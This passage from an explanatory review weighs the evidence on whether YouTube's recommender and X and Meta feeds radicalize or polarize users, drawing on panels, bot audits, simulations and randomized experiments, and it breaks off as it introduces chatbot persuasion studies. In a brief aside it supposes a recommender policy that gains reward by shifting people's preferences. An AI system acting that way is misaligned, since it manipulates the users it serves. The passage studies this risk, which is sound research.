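Some people did start watching far-right videos, and some of them went on to watch more, but on average the study found no push from the recommender. The lab's summary says the study still observed "individual-level radicalization", but the data don't measure belief, so the phrase can only refer to viewing. Homa Hosseinmardi told the Annenberg School for Communication (2021) that the public takes stories of individual radicalization "as proof of a systematic problem with the algorithm." Her study gives strong reason to doubt that inference, but it does not show that the stories are false.

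### Who watches extremist channels

The second panel was 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023). The extension logged the pages they visited and, unlike Nielsen's log, saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the recommendations on it. It ran from July 21 to December 31, 2020, and the typical participant stayed for 133 days. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants and weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

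Chen and colleagues sorted channels using lists from earlier studies, journalists and groups that monitor extremism. They counted 290 as extremist, including those of Stefan Molyneux and the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. Another 322 were "alternative", meaning they tried to make discredited views respectable by presenting them as unfairly excluded. Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for about a fifth of the time spent on alternative videos.

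Over those months, 6.1% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel and 15.4% watched one from an alternative channel, compared with 43.5% who watched a mainstream news channel. Among those who watched extremist channels, the median viewing time was 0.6 minutes a week.

In the sample of 1,181 participants, 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7% accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. The 0.6% figure represents about seven people, so it is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 4.6%. These heavy viewers watched a median of 16 hours of YouTube a week, compared with about 12 minutes for all participants, so part of the concentration reflects how unevenly people use YouTube in general. Even for mainstream news channels, 3.8% of participants accounted for 80% of the viewing.

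Because viewing is so uneven, 100 simulated users who all resemble the median participant would each watch extremist videos for no more than a few seconds a week. The group would look safe even if the policy harmed heavy viewers.

### Resentment and subscriptions

Many participants had answered questions about race and gender in a national survey in late 2018, more than a year and a half before the extension began recording. For 851 of them, the team could check whether those answers predicted what they watched in 2020. The best predictor was hostile sexism, which the survey measured on a scale from 1 to 5. In simplified form, the statistical model for alternative channels was

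log(expected minutes per week) = 1.7 × hostile sexism + terms for age, education and other traits

Because the model uses logarithms, each additional point on the scale multiplies the expected viewing time by e^1.7, or about 5.5. The model predicts that an otherwise typical person would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week at the bottom of the scale and 383 minutes at the top. For extremist channels, the prediction rises from 0.08 to 51 minutes, though the plausible range for the higher figure is 7 to 353. Racial resentment also predicted such viewing when the team tested it alone, but it added little once the model included hostile sexism.

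The 2020 audience had already expressed resentment in 2018, so what they watched in 2020 cannot have caused those earlier answers. But YouTube could have shaped their attitudes before 2018, as Chen and colleagues point out.

Viewing was also strongly associated with subscriptions. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of all views of extremist videos, and the figure for alternative channels was 92.9%. A subscription is a fairly clear sign that a viewer wants the content. It also leads YouTube to recommend more of that content, so the 70% drop that YouTube reported for "non-subscribed recommendations" is weak evidence about this audience.

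About 54% of the recommendations beside an extremist video pointed to another extremist or alternative one. Of the recommendations that viewers followed from extremist videos, about 74% led to extremist or alternative channels, a higher share than YouTube offered. A test using a sock puppet that clicked at random would have underestimated how much extreme content these viewers went on to watch.

Sites outside YouTube accounted for 46.6% of the visits to extremist videos, only somewhat more than the 41.7% for mainstream news. The kind of site differed more, with over 9% of views of extremist videos coming right after a visit to an alternative social network or forum such as Gab or 4chan, which have few users compared with Facebook or Twitter.

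Chen and colleagues also compared movement between alternative and extremist channels. An alternative video came just before 3.8% of visits to extremist videos, and an extremist video came just before 0.8% of visits to alternative videos. They conclude that people rarely moved from more extreme to less extreme content. However, the two percentages have very different bases. Participants watched almost six times as many alternative videos as extremist ones, so the number of moves in each direction was about equal.

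### Counting rabbit holes

Earlier writers had seldom said exactly what would count as a rabbit hole. Chen and colleagues set four conditions and applied them one after another, each time keeping only the visits that had met all the earlier ones:

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
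| The new video's channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The second condition excludes people who were already watching something equally extreme, and the last two exclude people who had already chosen such content by subscribing. This leaves the case that worries critics, in which YouTube takes someone to a more extreme kind of channel they hadn't subscribed to. Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel this way, and these visits made up 0.002% of the total.

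The two columns make the same events look very different. Participants watched about 1.1 million videos, so 0.01% of viewing is only roughly 110 visits, but those visits came from about one participant in 33 in less than half a year. A regulator who cares about how many people YouTube exposes to extreme channels should look at the share of participants.

The events themselves vary a lot. Chen and colleagues describe three that ended at an extremist channel:

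- One person watched a Wired video about the peoples of Middle-earth and then followed a recommendation to a video about ancient Ireland from a channel called Survive the Jive.
- Another searched for the conservative commentator Dinesh D'Souza, watched a video, and went on to one from PragerU, a conservative media organization.
- A third went from an English Heritage video to one titled "Stop The Steal.us", and from there to a video that alleged fraud in the 2020 election.

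In the first case, a viewer interested in legends may not have noticed anything political, and the event counted only because the team labels whole channels. The second began with a deliberate search for political content. The third looks like a small radicalization pathway. A single click can also meet all four conditions. The definition measures brief encounters with more extreme channels, and most of these encounters probably don't lead to radicalization.

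The team also found no clear rise in alternative or extremist viewing as sessions went on, and such videos did not make up a larger share of long sessions than of short ones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had found the same with different people, a different log and mostly earlier years, so the result is more convincing than it would be from either study alone.

### Why the count is a lower bound

Chen and colleagues say their figures should be read as a lower bound on how often people encountered rabbit holes in 2020, partly because the extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox on computers. It missed any recommendation to an extremist channel that a participant followed on a phone. Including phone viewing could therefore only raise the share of participants who had such an experience. It could raise or lower the share of visits, because phone viewing might contain proportionally more rabbit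 holes or fewer.

The people most likely to watch extremist videos were hard to recruit. YouGov invited 1,000 people with especially high levels of resentment, and just 97 installed the extension, compared with 778 of 2,000 in the nationally representative group. People who voted for Donald Trump in 2016 made up 33% of the full survey sample but only 19% of those who installed the extension, even after weighting. Weighting counts the few resentful participants more heavily, but the study still has no data on what the resentful people who didn't install the extension watched. The team also used three months of earlier browser history to check whether people behaved differently once they knew they were being observed, and found no discernible change.

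Timing may also have lowered the count. Someone YouTube led to an extremist channel in 2017 might have subscribed by 2020. The third and fourth conditions would then exclude that person's visits, even though critics had such people in mind. The authors acknowledge that susceptible people may have been radicalized before the study began.

For these reasons, the study shows only that in late 2020 recommendations seldom took non-subscribers to more extreme channels when they watched on a computer. This is a narrower conclusion than "YouTube has no rabbit holes". The 3.0% is not a lower bound on radicalization, because nobody asked the participants about their views again after they had watched these videos.

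### Watch histories joined to beliefs

Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) came closer to measuring radicalization. They combined a year of YouTube watch history with two surveys of the same 1,100 Americans, in August 2021 and August 2022. The surveys covered race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change, and each person answered questions on the same two issues both times. For each issue, people rated four statements on a seven-point scale, including one about whether they would continue to support an organization fighting for their beliefs even if it sometimes resorted to violence. Each person's score was the average of the four ratings. It measures willingness to support illegal or violent action, not how far left or right someone is.

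For each person, the researchers took the larger of the two changes in score. These changes averaged 0.47 points, with a standard deviation of 0.98. The researchers labeled people "more extreme" if their change was more than one standard deviation above the average, or more than 1.45 points. That group was 158 people, 14.4% of the sample.

A cut-off of one standard deviation selects a similar share of almost any population, so this result doesn't show that one in seven YouTube users radicalized in a year. In a bell curve, about 16% of cases lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, whether the changes are large, small or pure survey noise. The group would also include a person who went from 1 to 2.5 on the seven-point scale, even though 2.5 still means rejecting violence and lawbreaking.

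Taking the larger of two changes raises the numbers further. If someone's score rises by 1.5 on vaccines and falls by 1.5 on immigration, their average has not changed, but the method records a rise of 1.5 and puts them in the "more extreme" group. Looking at each issue separately, Chandio and Nithyanand found average increases of only 0.06 to 0.13 points, with most people close to zero.

Those small averages are useful for calibrating a simulated user, because they show that the typical person's support for political violence hardly changed over a year of ordinary life, including whatever YouTube recommended. The study is less helpful about the largest changes, since with only two surveys we can't tell whether someone came to accept violence or answered carelessly in 2022. A third survey could have shown whether the high scores lasted.

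To study viewing, the researchers kept only people with at least 50 recorded videos, which left 52 of the 158. They compared these 52 with 286 people whose scores had stayed within one standard deviation of the average. A program counted words associated with anger, grievance and similar themes in the titles and transcripts of the videos each group watched. Over the year, the videos of the "more extreme" group scored 6.8% higher on anger and 13% higher on grievance.

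The trend over time does not fit the explanation that increasingly angry videos made these people more extreme. According to the paper's text, the group's exposure to anger fell by 31% between the first and last quarters of the study, and its exposure to grievance fell by 20%. The paper's quarter-by-quarter figures imply drops of about 27% and 37%, so the direction is clearer than the size. In the comparison group, exposure to anger rose by 11% and exposure to grievance by 1%. Videos watched early in the year could still have had an effect, since the surveys don't show when people's views changed.

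The group's favorite channels were not especially extreme either. The researchers identified 34 channels that its members watched unusually heavily. About 70% were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC, Fox and Ben Shapiro's show. The 34 channels used 39.8% more angry language than channels the group watched less, many of which were entertainment channels such as FailArmy. Much of that gap may come from subject matter, since news channels cover events such as wars.

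Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether changes in what channels produced came before changes in what people watched. Among the "more extreme" group, the production of angry content helped predict how much of it people watched three days later, and viewing also helped predict production. They interpret this as a feedback loop between creators and audiences. But the test shows only that each series helps forecast the other, and a big news event could drive both. The study has no data on recommendations. It also did not analyze people whose scores fell, so it can't show whether they too had watched a lot of angry news.

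### What panels miss

Most panels record what people click but not what the recommender offers them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, name this as the main reason panels cannot separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own choices. If YouTube offers someone a conspiracy video on 31 evenings and they click only on the last evening, a browsing log shows one click. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by saving the recommendations beside each video, but they did not count those on the homepage.

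The first encounter is also hard to observe. Someone who discovers a channel through a recommendation, subscribes, and then watches 200 of its videos will look like a committed fan in almost every record. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* notes that Chen and colleagues' results do not rule out a role for the recommender in introducing viewers to extremist content. A panel would have to start before that first click to capture it, and the two that measured attitudes began in 2020 and 2021. The Nielsen records go back to 2016 but don't include recommendations, so none of the three panels can show what YouTube was offering real people when Tufekci wrote her article.

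Neither of the panels that tested the recommender recorded viewing on phones. Chandio and Nithyanand's participants could also switch tracking off at any time, and some may have been tracked on only one of their devices. Someone who watches cooking videos on a laptop and political videos on a phone would look apolitical in such data.

Finally, the people who matter most to the tester may be too rare to appear in a panel. About seven participants accounted for most of the extremist viewing in Chen and colleagues' study. That is too few to distinguish types of heavy viewer, let alone to capture the rare person whose beliefs change drastically within weeks. A larger panel would help only if such people agreed to join, and most of the highly resentful people YouGov invited did not.

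## Studies that separate the recommender from the viewer's choices

Suppose someone watches 100 political videos on YouTube in a month, and 30 of them come from far-right channels. A panel study would record the 30 videos, and an audit could record what YouTube recommends to a similar account. To measure the recommender's effect, researchers would also need to know how many far-right videos the same person would have watched without it. If the person would have watched 10, the recommender added 20, but if the person would have watched 40, it reduced the total by 10, even if all 30 videos came from recommendations.

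Researchers call this unobserved alternative a counterfactual. Homa Hosseinmardi said in an interview with the Computational Social Science Lab that only the platforms could create a version of their service without the algorithm. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains that outsiders can't rerun a recommender with one input changed. They can only observe what real accounts receive.

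*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes a 2024 Twitter audit that came closer to a comparison with and without the recommender. Some sock puppets used "Who to Follow" suggestions to build their networks, while others ignored them. Those that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks. But the sock puppets' preferences were a programmed random process, so the result may not hold for people.

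Two teams have studied YouTube by doing the reverse. They kept the recommender and replaced the viewer's choices with a fixed rule.

### Bots that replay real histories

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used Nielsen's desktop records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. They took 24,871 runs of 120 consecutive videos from the histories of people who had watched at least 140. Each channel had a political score, derived partly from Reddit data, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Videos from channels scoring within 0.08 of zero counted as center, those from 0.08 to 0.16 as right, and anything higher as far right.

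The experiment then had three steps:

1. Four bots, each with its own Google account, watched the first 60 videos of one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four.
2. One of them, the control bot, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had really watched.
3. The other three, the "counterfactual bots", followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always played the "up next" video, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

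The team defined the person's preference as the difference between the two kinds of bot:

preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

If the control bot's videos average 0.20 and the "up next" bot's average 0.12, the preference is 0.08. A positive number means the person chose videos further to the right than the recommender would have served on its own.

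The team ran the experiment on 125 "focal users", 32 with centrist histories and 93 with far-right ones, which the team divided into low, medium and high groups. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the larger sample, so the researchers used every medium and high one they had. They repeated each run up to three times because YouTube gives slightly different recommendations even to identical accounts.

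On average, all three kinds of rule-following bot watched less partisan videos than the control bot. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers and small for centrist viewers, with an effect size below 0.2 for centrists according to Hosseinmardi and colleagues' preprint. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate, followed by the "up next" video and then the sidebar as a whole.

A regression shows how the gap depends on the person's history. For the "up next" bot, leaving out the terms that round to zero, it is

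preference = 0.029 + 0.003 × far-right videos − 0.001 × centrist videos

where the counts come from the first 60 videos. For a history with 30 of each, the predicted gap is 0.089, slightly more than the width of the whole "right" category. For 60 centrist videos it is about −0.03, so the bot would end up a little to the right of the person. The coefficients are heavily rounded, so that last figure is rough. The gap did not grow or shrink as the bots went deeper, which is evidence against steady escalation over 60 videos.

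The team found a similar moderating effect for far-left viewers, and again when the bots for the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribed to their three most-watched channels. The subscription test is useful because Chen and colleagues had found that subscribers account for most extremist viewing.

In the 2021 panel, people watched more far-right content after a burst of it, either because the burst reflected a change in taste or because YouTube had overreacted to it. The bots also help distinguish these explanations. In the new experiment, the gap between what people watched and what the bots watched generally grew with the length of the burst. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the later viewing came from the person's own taste. That seems right for the viewing after the burst, but a recommendation could still have started the burst.

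These results apply to YouTube on desktop computers after 2019. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the team can't rule out that a slower experiment would have turned out differently. The University of Pennsylvania's announcement of the study, Reissman and Gardiner's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, has a broader headline than the experiment supports, because the experiment measured only the politics of videos.

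### How long a far-right history lasts

In a second experiment, the team tested how soon recommendations change after a viewer starts watching different videos. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist person's history.

After about 30 centrist videos, the bot's sidebar looked the same as a centrist viewer's, whether the bot had started with 30 far-right videos or 120. That would take about six days for someone who watches five videos a day. The homepage took about as long to become neutral on average, but it still showed a small share of far-right videos after 90 centrist ones, and it changed more slowly for bots with the longer history.

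This is much slower than the exit from the Far Right in the 360-bot audit, but an exit there only required the new category to outnumber the old one, while Hosseinmardi's team waited until the sidebar showed no trace of the old history.

However, a bot that switches to centrist videos never goes back. A person trying to stop watching far-right channels might click one of their videos on the homepage three weeks later, and the experiment doesn't show what YouTube would recommend after that.

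### Real accounts with fixed clicks

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison with human participants in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They recruited 1,639 American YouTube users in the fall of 2020. Participants stayed logged in to their own accounts so that YouTube could draw on their real histories, and a browser plug-in recorded the recommendations they received.

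Each participant started from one of 24 political and nonpolitical videos, chosen at random. In the "preference" condition, people clicked whichever recommended video interested them most. In the "audit" condition, they followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. A difference that appears only in the preference condition must depend on what people choose.

Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when they could choose, but not under the fixed rules. Brown and colleagues therefore attribute these mild echo chambers mainly to users.

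Rabbit holes in the looser sense appeared in both conditions. The politics of the current video strongly predicted the politics of the next recommendations, and the influence of earlier videos faded after about two videos. Recommendations also covered a narrower political range as people went on. They did not become more extreme on average, but they did drift toward moderately conservative videos for both Democrats and Republicans. Co-author Megan Brown compared the level they reached to about that of The Wall Street Journal in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022).

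This drift is compatible with the bot study, because a video at that level is a step toward the center for a far-right viewer and a step to the right for a liberal. The cause is unclear. The data can't show whether YouTube favors such videos or has more of them. According to *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a blog post about the study, the researchers also suggest that conservative videos may attract more views, watch time or likes.

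The study covers a single session, and its participants were volunteers rather than a random sample. People who click "the most interesting" video while researchers record them may also choose more carefully than they normally would.

### The 3% who did go deeper

*Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, an earlier Brookings account of the project, describes 527 participants who all followed fixed rules for 20 clicks. Of these, 14 (about 3%) ended up in what the team then called a rabbit hole. Their recommendations were further left or right than 95% of all recommendations in the study and covered a narrow political range, with a variance below 0.4 on a scale from −2 to +2.

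The 3% figure is not in the abstract of the 2026 article by Brown and colleagues or in the detailed summary from their research center. Both say that the team found no evidence of radicalization pathways, and the summary adds the qualifier "on average". The figure should therefore be cited as a result from 2022.

The team used "rabbit hole" differently in the two versions. In 2022, recommendations had to become both narrower and more extreme to count as one. In 2026, the team calls that a "radicalization pathway" and uses "content rabbit hole" for recommendations that resemble the current video. The early version could therefore report few rabbit holes and the later one strong evidence of them even if YouTube had changed nothing.

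One finding changed between the 2022 and 2026 versions. In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues wrote that the algorithm itself pushed people into mild echo chambers, whereas the 2026 version attributes the echo chambers primarily to user behavior. The earlier analysis compared liberals with conservatives and the later one compares Republicans with everyone else, which may account for part of the difference.

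Brown told The Markup that the 3% were "a very concerning outlier" because 3% of everyone on YouTube is a very large number of people. The study doesn't justify that extrapolation. The participants were recruited through Facebook ads, and even a random sample of that size would only narrow the figure to roughly 1.6% to 4.4%. The cut-off is also relative, since some recommendations will always be more extreme than 95% of the rest, even if all of them are moderate. The participants were also following instructions, and might have reached different videos if they had chosen for themselves.

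Still, the 14 cases are direct evidence that YouTube's recommendations could lead some real accounts to a narrower and more extreme range of videos without the viewer's choices playing a part, at a time when the average path led to mildly conservative videos.

### The amplification paradox

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a small simulation to offer a possible explanation for why a recommender could favor extreme videos when an audit follows it blindly, even though panels don't show it driving people to watch them. Horta Ribeiro and West also worked on the bot study.

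The simulation has 600 users and 600 items in five political categories, from far left to far right. Each item has a "utility" for each user, which measures how much the user would want it. Center items appeal moderately to many users, while far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few.

The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which means that it suggests what similar users have watched. To score an item for one user, it finds the 10 users with the most similar histories and calculates

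score = (sum of the similarities of those who watched the item) ÷ (sum of all 10 similarities)

If there were only three similar users, with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, an item that the first and third had watched would score (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5), or 0.7. The simulated user sees 20 recommendations at a time and picks one.

In the first simulation, users picked items at random, as in an audit that ignores viewers' preferences. Wherever they started, they saw more and more items from the two extremes. For users who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps.

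In the second, users were more likely to pick items with higher utility for them. Those who started in the center rarely received or chose far-right or far-left items. To judge the recommender's effect, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared what users watched with what they would have picked from the whole catalog according to their tastes. If a user would have picked 25% far-right items but watches 15%, the recommender has "deamplified" those items. On average, it deamplified both far-right and far-left items.

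The simulated recommender has no information about politics. The result depends only on how niche the content is, and the researchers note that videos about Japanese carpentry could produce the same result.

### How well the paradox fits the evidence

Some of the evidence fits the simulation. Chen and colleagues found that nonsubscribers rarely followed recommendations to extremist channels, but they also rarely saw any, so they had few chances to reject them. The simulation also implies that people who want extreme content must look for some of it outside the recommendations, which matches the panel studies, where subscriptions and outside links were important.

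Less evidence supports the other half of the paradox, the idea that blindly following YouTube's recommendations leads to extremes. The largest sock-puppet audit found only a small pull toward extremes. The counterfactual bots that started with far-right histories and blindly followed recommendations moved toward the center, the opposite of the result in the first simulation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite the 2022 paper by Brown's team as another audit that found a pull toward extremes, but that paper reported that few people went down such rabbit holes.

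The simulation can therefore explain why one kind of audit result looks worse than the panel results. Most of the other results don't need this explanation, because several audits and both fixed-click experiments found, as the panels did, that the average pull toward extremes is weak. The increase in the simulation is also modest. Far-right items make up 12.5% of its catalog, so the 13% at the first step is about what a random draw would give.

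Horta Ribeiro and colleagues claim only an "existence proof", meaning that at least one reasonable set of assumptions produces both results, and they tested one set. The most important assumption here is that tastes never change. A simulated user who has watched 60 far-right items wants the next one exactly as much as the first, so the simulation can't represent radicalization or the change in tastes that Tufekci described. A manipulation test that used simulated users like these couldn't detect a policy that gains reward by changing what people want.

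The paper's practical advice that audits should imitate how people choose is still sound, and newer audits try to follow it. *PersonaAct* (2026) built AI agents from real short-video users' browsing records and interviews, and trained them to predict what each person would do. On the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou, the variety of recommended content declined as the agents kept watching. The platforms also differed in how hard it was to shift their feeds by changing the agents' behavior. These measures concern only variety, so they don't show whether the feeds narrowed toward extremism or toward a harmless topic such as cooking.

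### Past recommendations in the replayed histories

The control bot in Hosseinmardi's study replays the videos a person watched, some of which the person reached through recommendations. It therefore doesn't show what the person would have watched without a recommender.

Suppose a viewer's sidebar always lists 20 videos, two of them far-right, and the viewer picks a far-right one every time. A bot that picks at random would do so 10% of the time. Under the study's formula, the whole gap would count as the viewer's preference, and the recommender would count as moderating. Yet without the sidebar, the viewer might never have heard of those channels or watched their videos. The recommender can therefore offer a more moderate mix than the viewer chooses and still be the reason the viewer sees far-right videos at all.

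The same problem affects the 60 videos that all four bots watch at the start, because earlier recommendations may have shaped the taste those videos reflect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) formalizes this problem. Researchers can't tell directly from a person's interactions under one policy, π, what that person's preferences would have been if another policy, π′, had been in use from the first step. The paper proposes estimating the person's state before the first interaction and then predicting how π′ would have changed it. That requires a model of how people's preferences change, which is much of what the rabbit-hole debate is about.

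Brown's participants also came with real histories, so fixing their clicks for one session removed their choices from that session only. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a fixed percentage of blame for the recommender and for the viewer. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* recommends testing each stage of the loop between people and recommenders separately, for instance which items people pick from a given list. The two YouTube studies show fairly well what the recommender does next with a viewer who already has established tastes, which is one stage of that loop.

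### Who could be missing from the averages

A recommender can have a moderating effect on average and still push a few people the other way. Suppose recommendations pull 90 of the 93 far-right histories toward the center by 0.10 each and push the other three outward by 0.20 each. The average shift would still be about 0.09 toward the center. It would also be hard to tell whether those three were unusual people or chance results, because each history has at most three runs and recommendations vary even between identical accounts.

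The choice of histories matters even more. Hosseinmardi's team included many heavy far-right viewers because few would otherwise appear in the sample. This makes the study informative about people who already watch the far right, but the rabbit-hole claim is mainly about people who don't yet. Only 32 of the 125 histories were centrist. If YouTube pushed one centrist viewer in 100 toward the far right, a random sample of 32 would have about a 28% chance of including at least one of them. The main experiment used only two of the team's eight groups, centrist and far-right, which left out most viewers in between.

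## Randomized experiments on how far feeds and chatbots move beliefs

The bot and fixed-click experiments on YouTube didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. To find out, researchers assign people at random to different feeds and survey them afterward. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference in their answers estimates the feed's average effect. Other teams have used the same method with chatbots that argue.

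Some experiments report effects in points out of 100, and others in standard deviations, which compare an effect with how much people's answers normally differ. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone in the middle past about 4% of the population, and a shift of 0.5 moves that person past about 19%.

### A copy of YouTube with adjustable recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) covers four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a website that imitated YouTube. In the first three, people watched up to five real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and after each one the site offered four more. Two of the four took the same side as the video just watched if the recommendations were "balanced", and three did if they were "slanted". Liberals and conservatives started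 with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before and right after the session, and the team averaged the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of chosen videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. In the third experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted.

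Attitudes barely moved, and most differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 3 points further to the right on a 100-point scale and moderates who had started with a conservative video 5 points to the right.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either stayed at one level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on attitudes. The side the videos took had a modest effect on moderates' attitudes. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new.

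This is good evidence against the idea that one evening of slanted recommendations changes most viewers' politics. The researchers say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of highly susceptible people. The first three experiments could reliably detect average effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the index. If 1% of participants had moved halfway across the scale and nobody else had moved, the average would have changed by only 0.005, which is too little to detect reliably.

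The team found no sign that effects varied with age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but susceptible people may not differ from others in those ways. A much larger experiment would be difficult because the team already had trouble finding enough people for such long sessions. The recommendations also were not based on participants' own viewing histories.

### Two experiments on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had participants install a browser extension that reordered posts in their real X feeds as the page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility toward democracy or the other party, such as support for partisan violence, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

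The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension did not change feeds for the first three. Over the next seven days, one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more. The 1,256 people who finished then rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by an average of 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered them by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79).

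Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American partisan hostility, but both intervals come close to zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. The effects did not differ significantly between the groups the team had planned to compare. The scale measures feelings toward a party, and a person can become colder toward Republicans without changing any policy opinions.

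The second experiment did measure opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed selects and orders posts, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the team could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

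Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed (interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined policy priorities with views on current news. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes.

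Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect outlasts a return to the chronological feed. They base this on the difference between people who switched the algorithm on and a separate group who switched it off, and on the accounts people followed. However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again.

Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. The team calculated what a chronological feed would have shown these users by then, and the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for users who had never switched. They would therefore have kept seeing more conservative posts after switching back, which is fairly good evidence that the change in exposure lasts but weaker evidence that any change in opinion does.

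The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, wrote that the followed accounts explain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off have different effects. In the paper, the team says only that these accounts help explain the difference, because people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the team couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. The main result also depends on 1,206 people, the quarter of the sample who started on the chronological feed.

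### Why the Meta experiments found no effect

Two earlier experiments, conducted with Meta around the 2020 US election, found no such shift. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds. People spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their polarization and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

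In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but showed people less content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups for three months. This content fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what they saw. Among 23,377 users, none of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

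One likely reason for the difference is whether an experiment added something to people's feeds or took it away. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had used it for some time, and doing so on X had no effect either. These people may already follow the accounts the algorithm suggested. Nyhan and colleagues warn that showing people less like-minded content may not reduce polarization as much as showing them more would increase it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues got an effect by removing posts.

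The kind of content probably matters too. Nyhan and colleagues selected posts by the politics of their source, which reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, whereas Piccardi's team removed about nine in ten hostile posts. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain similarly concluded that interventions aimed at animosity have measurable effects, while those that only adjust ideological exposure often do little. The expert cautioned that the heated 2024 campaign may have enlarged the effect Piccardi's team found.

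Facebook also shows people much less politics than X does. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook in 2020, and roughly half of the posts in both feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X. A large change to a Facebook feed may therefore change someone's total political information only slightly.

The results also overlap, because in both the X and Meta experiments, switching people between algorithmic and chronological feeds did not change hostility between parties. The opinions that did change on X were about current events, on which people may have had less settled views.

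### Persuasion by chatbot

In experiments, chatbots have moved opinions further than feeds have, at least right after the conversation. A chatbot can answer the exact objection a person has just raised, while a feed can only choose among existing posts.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

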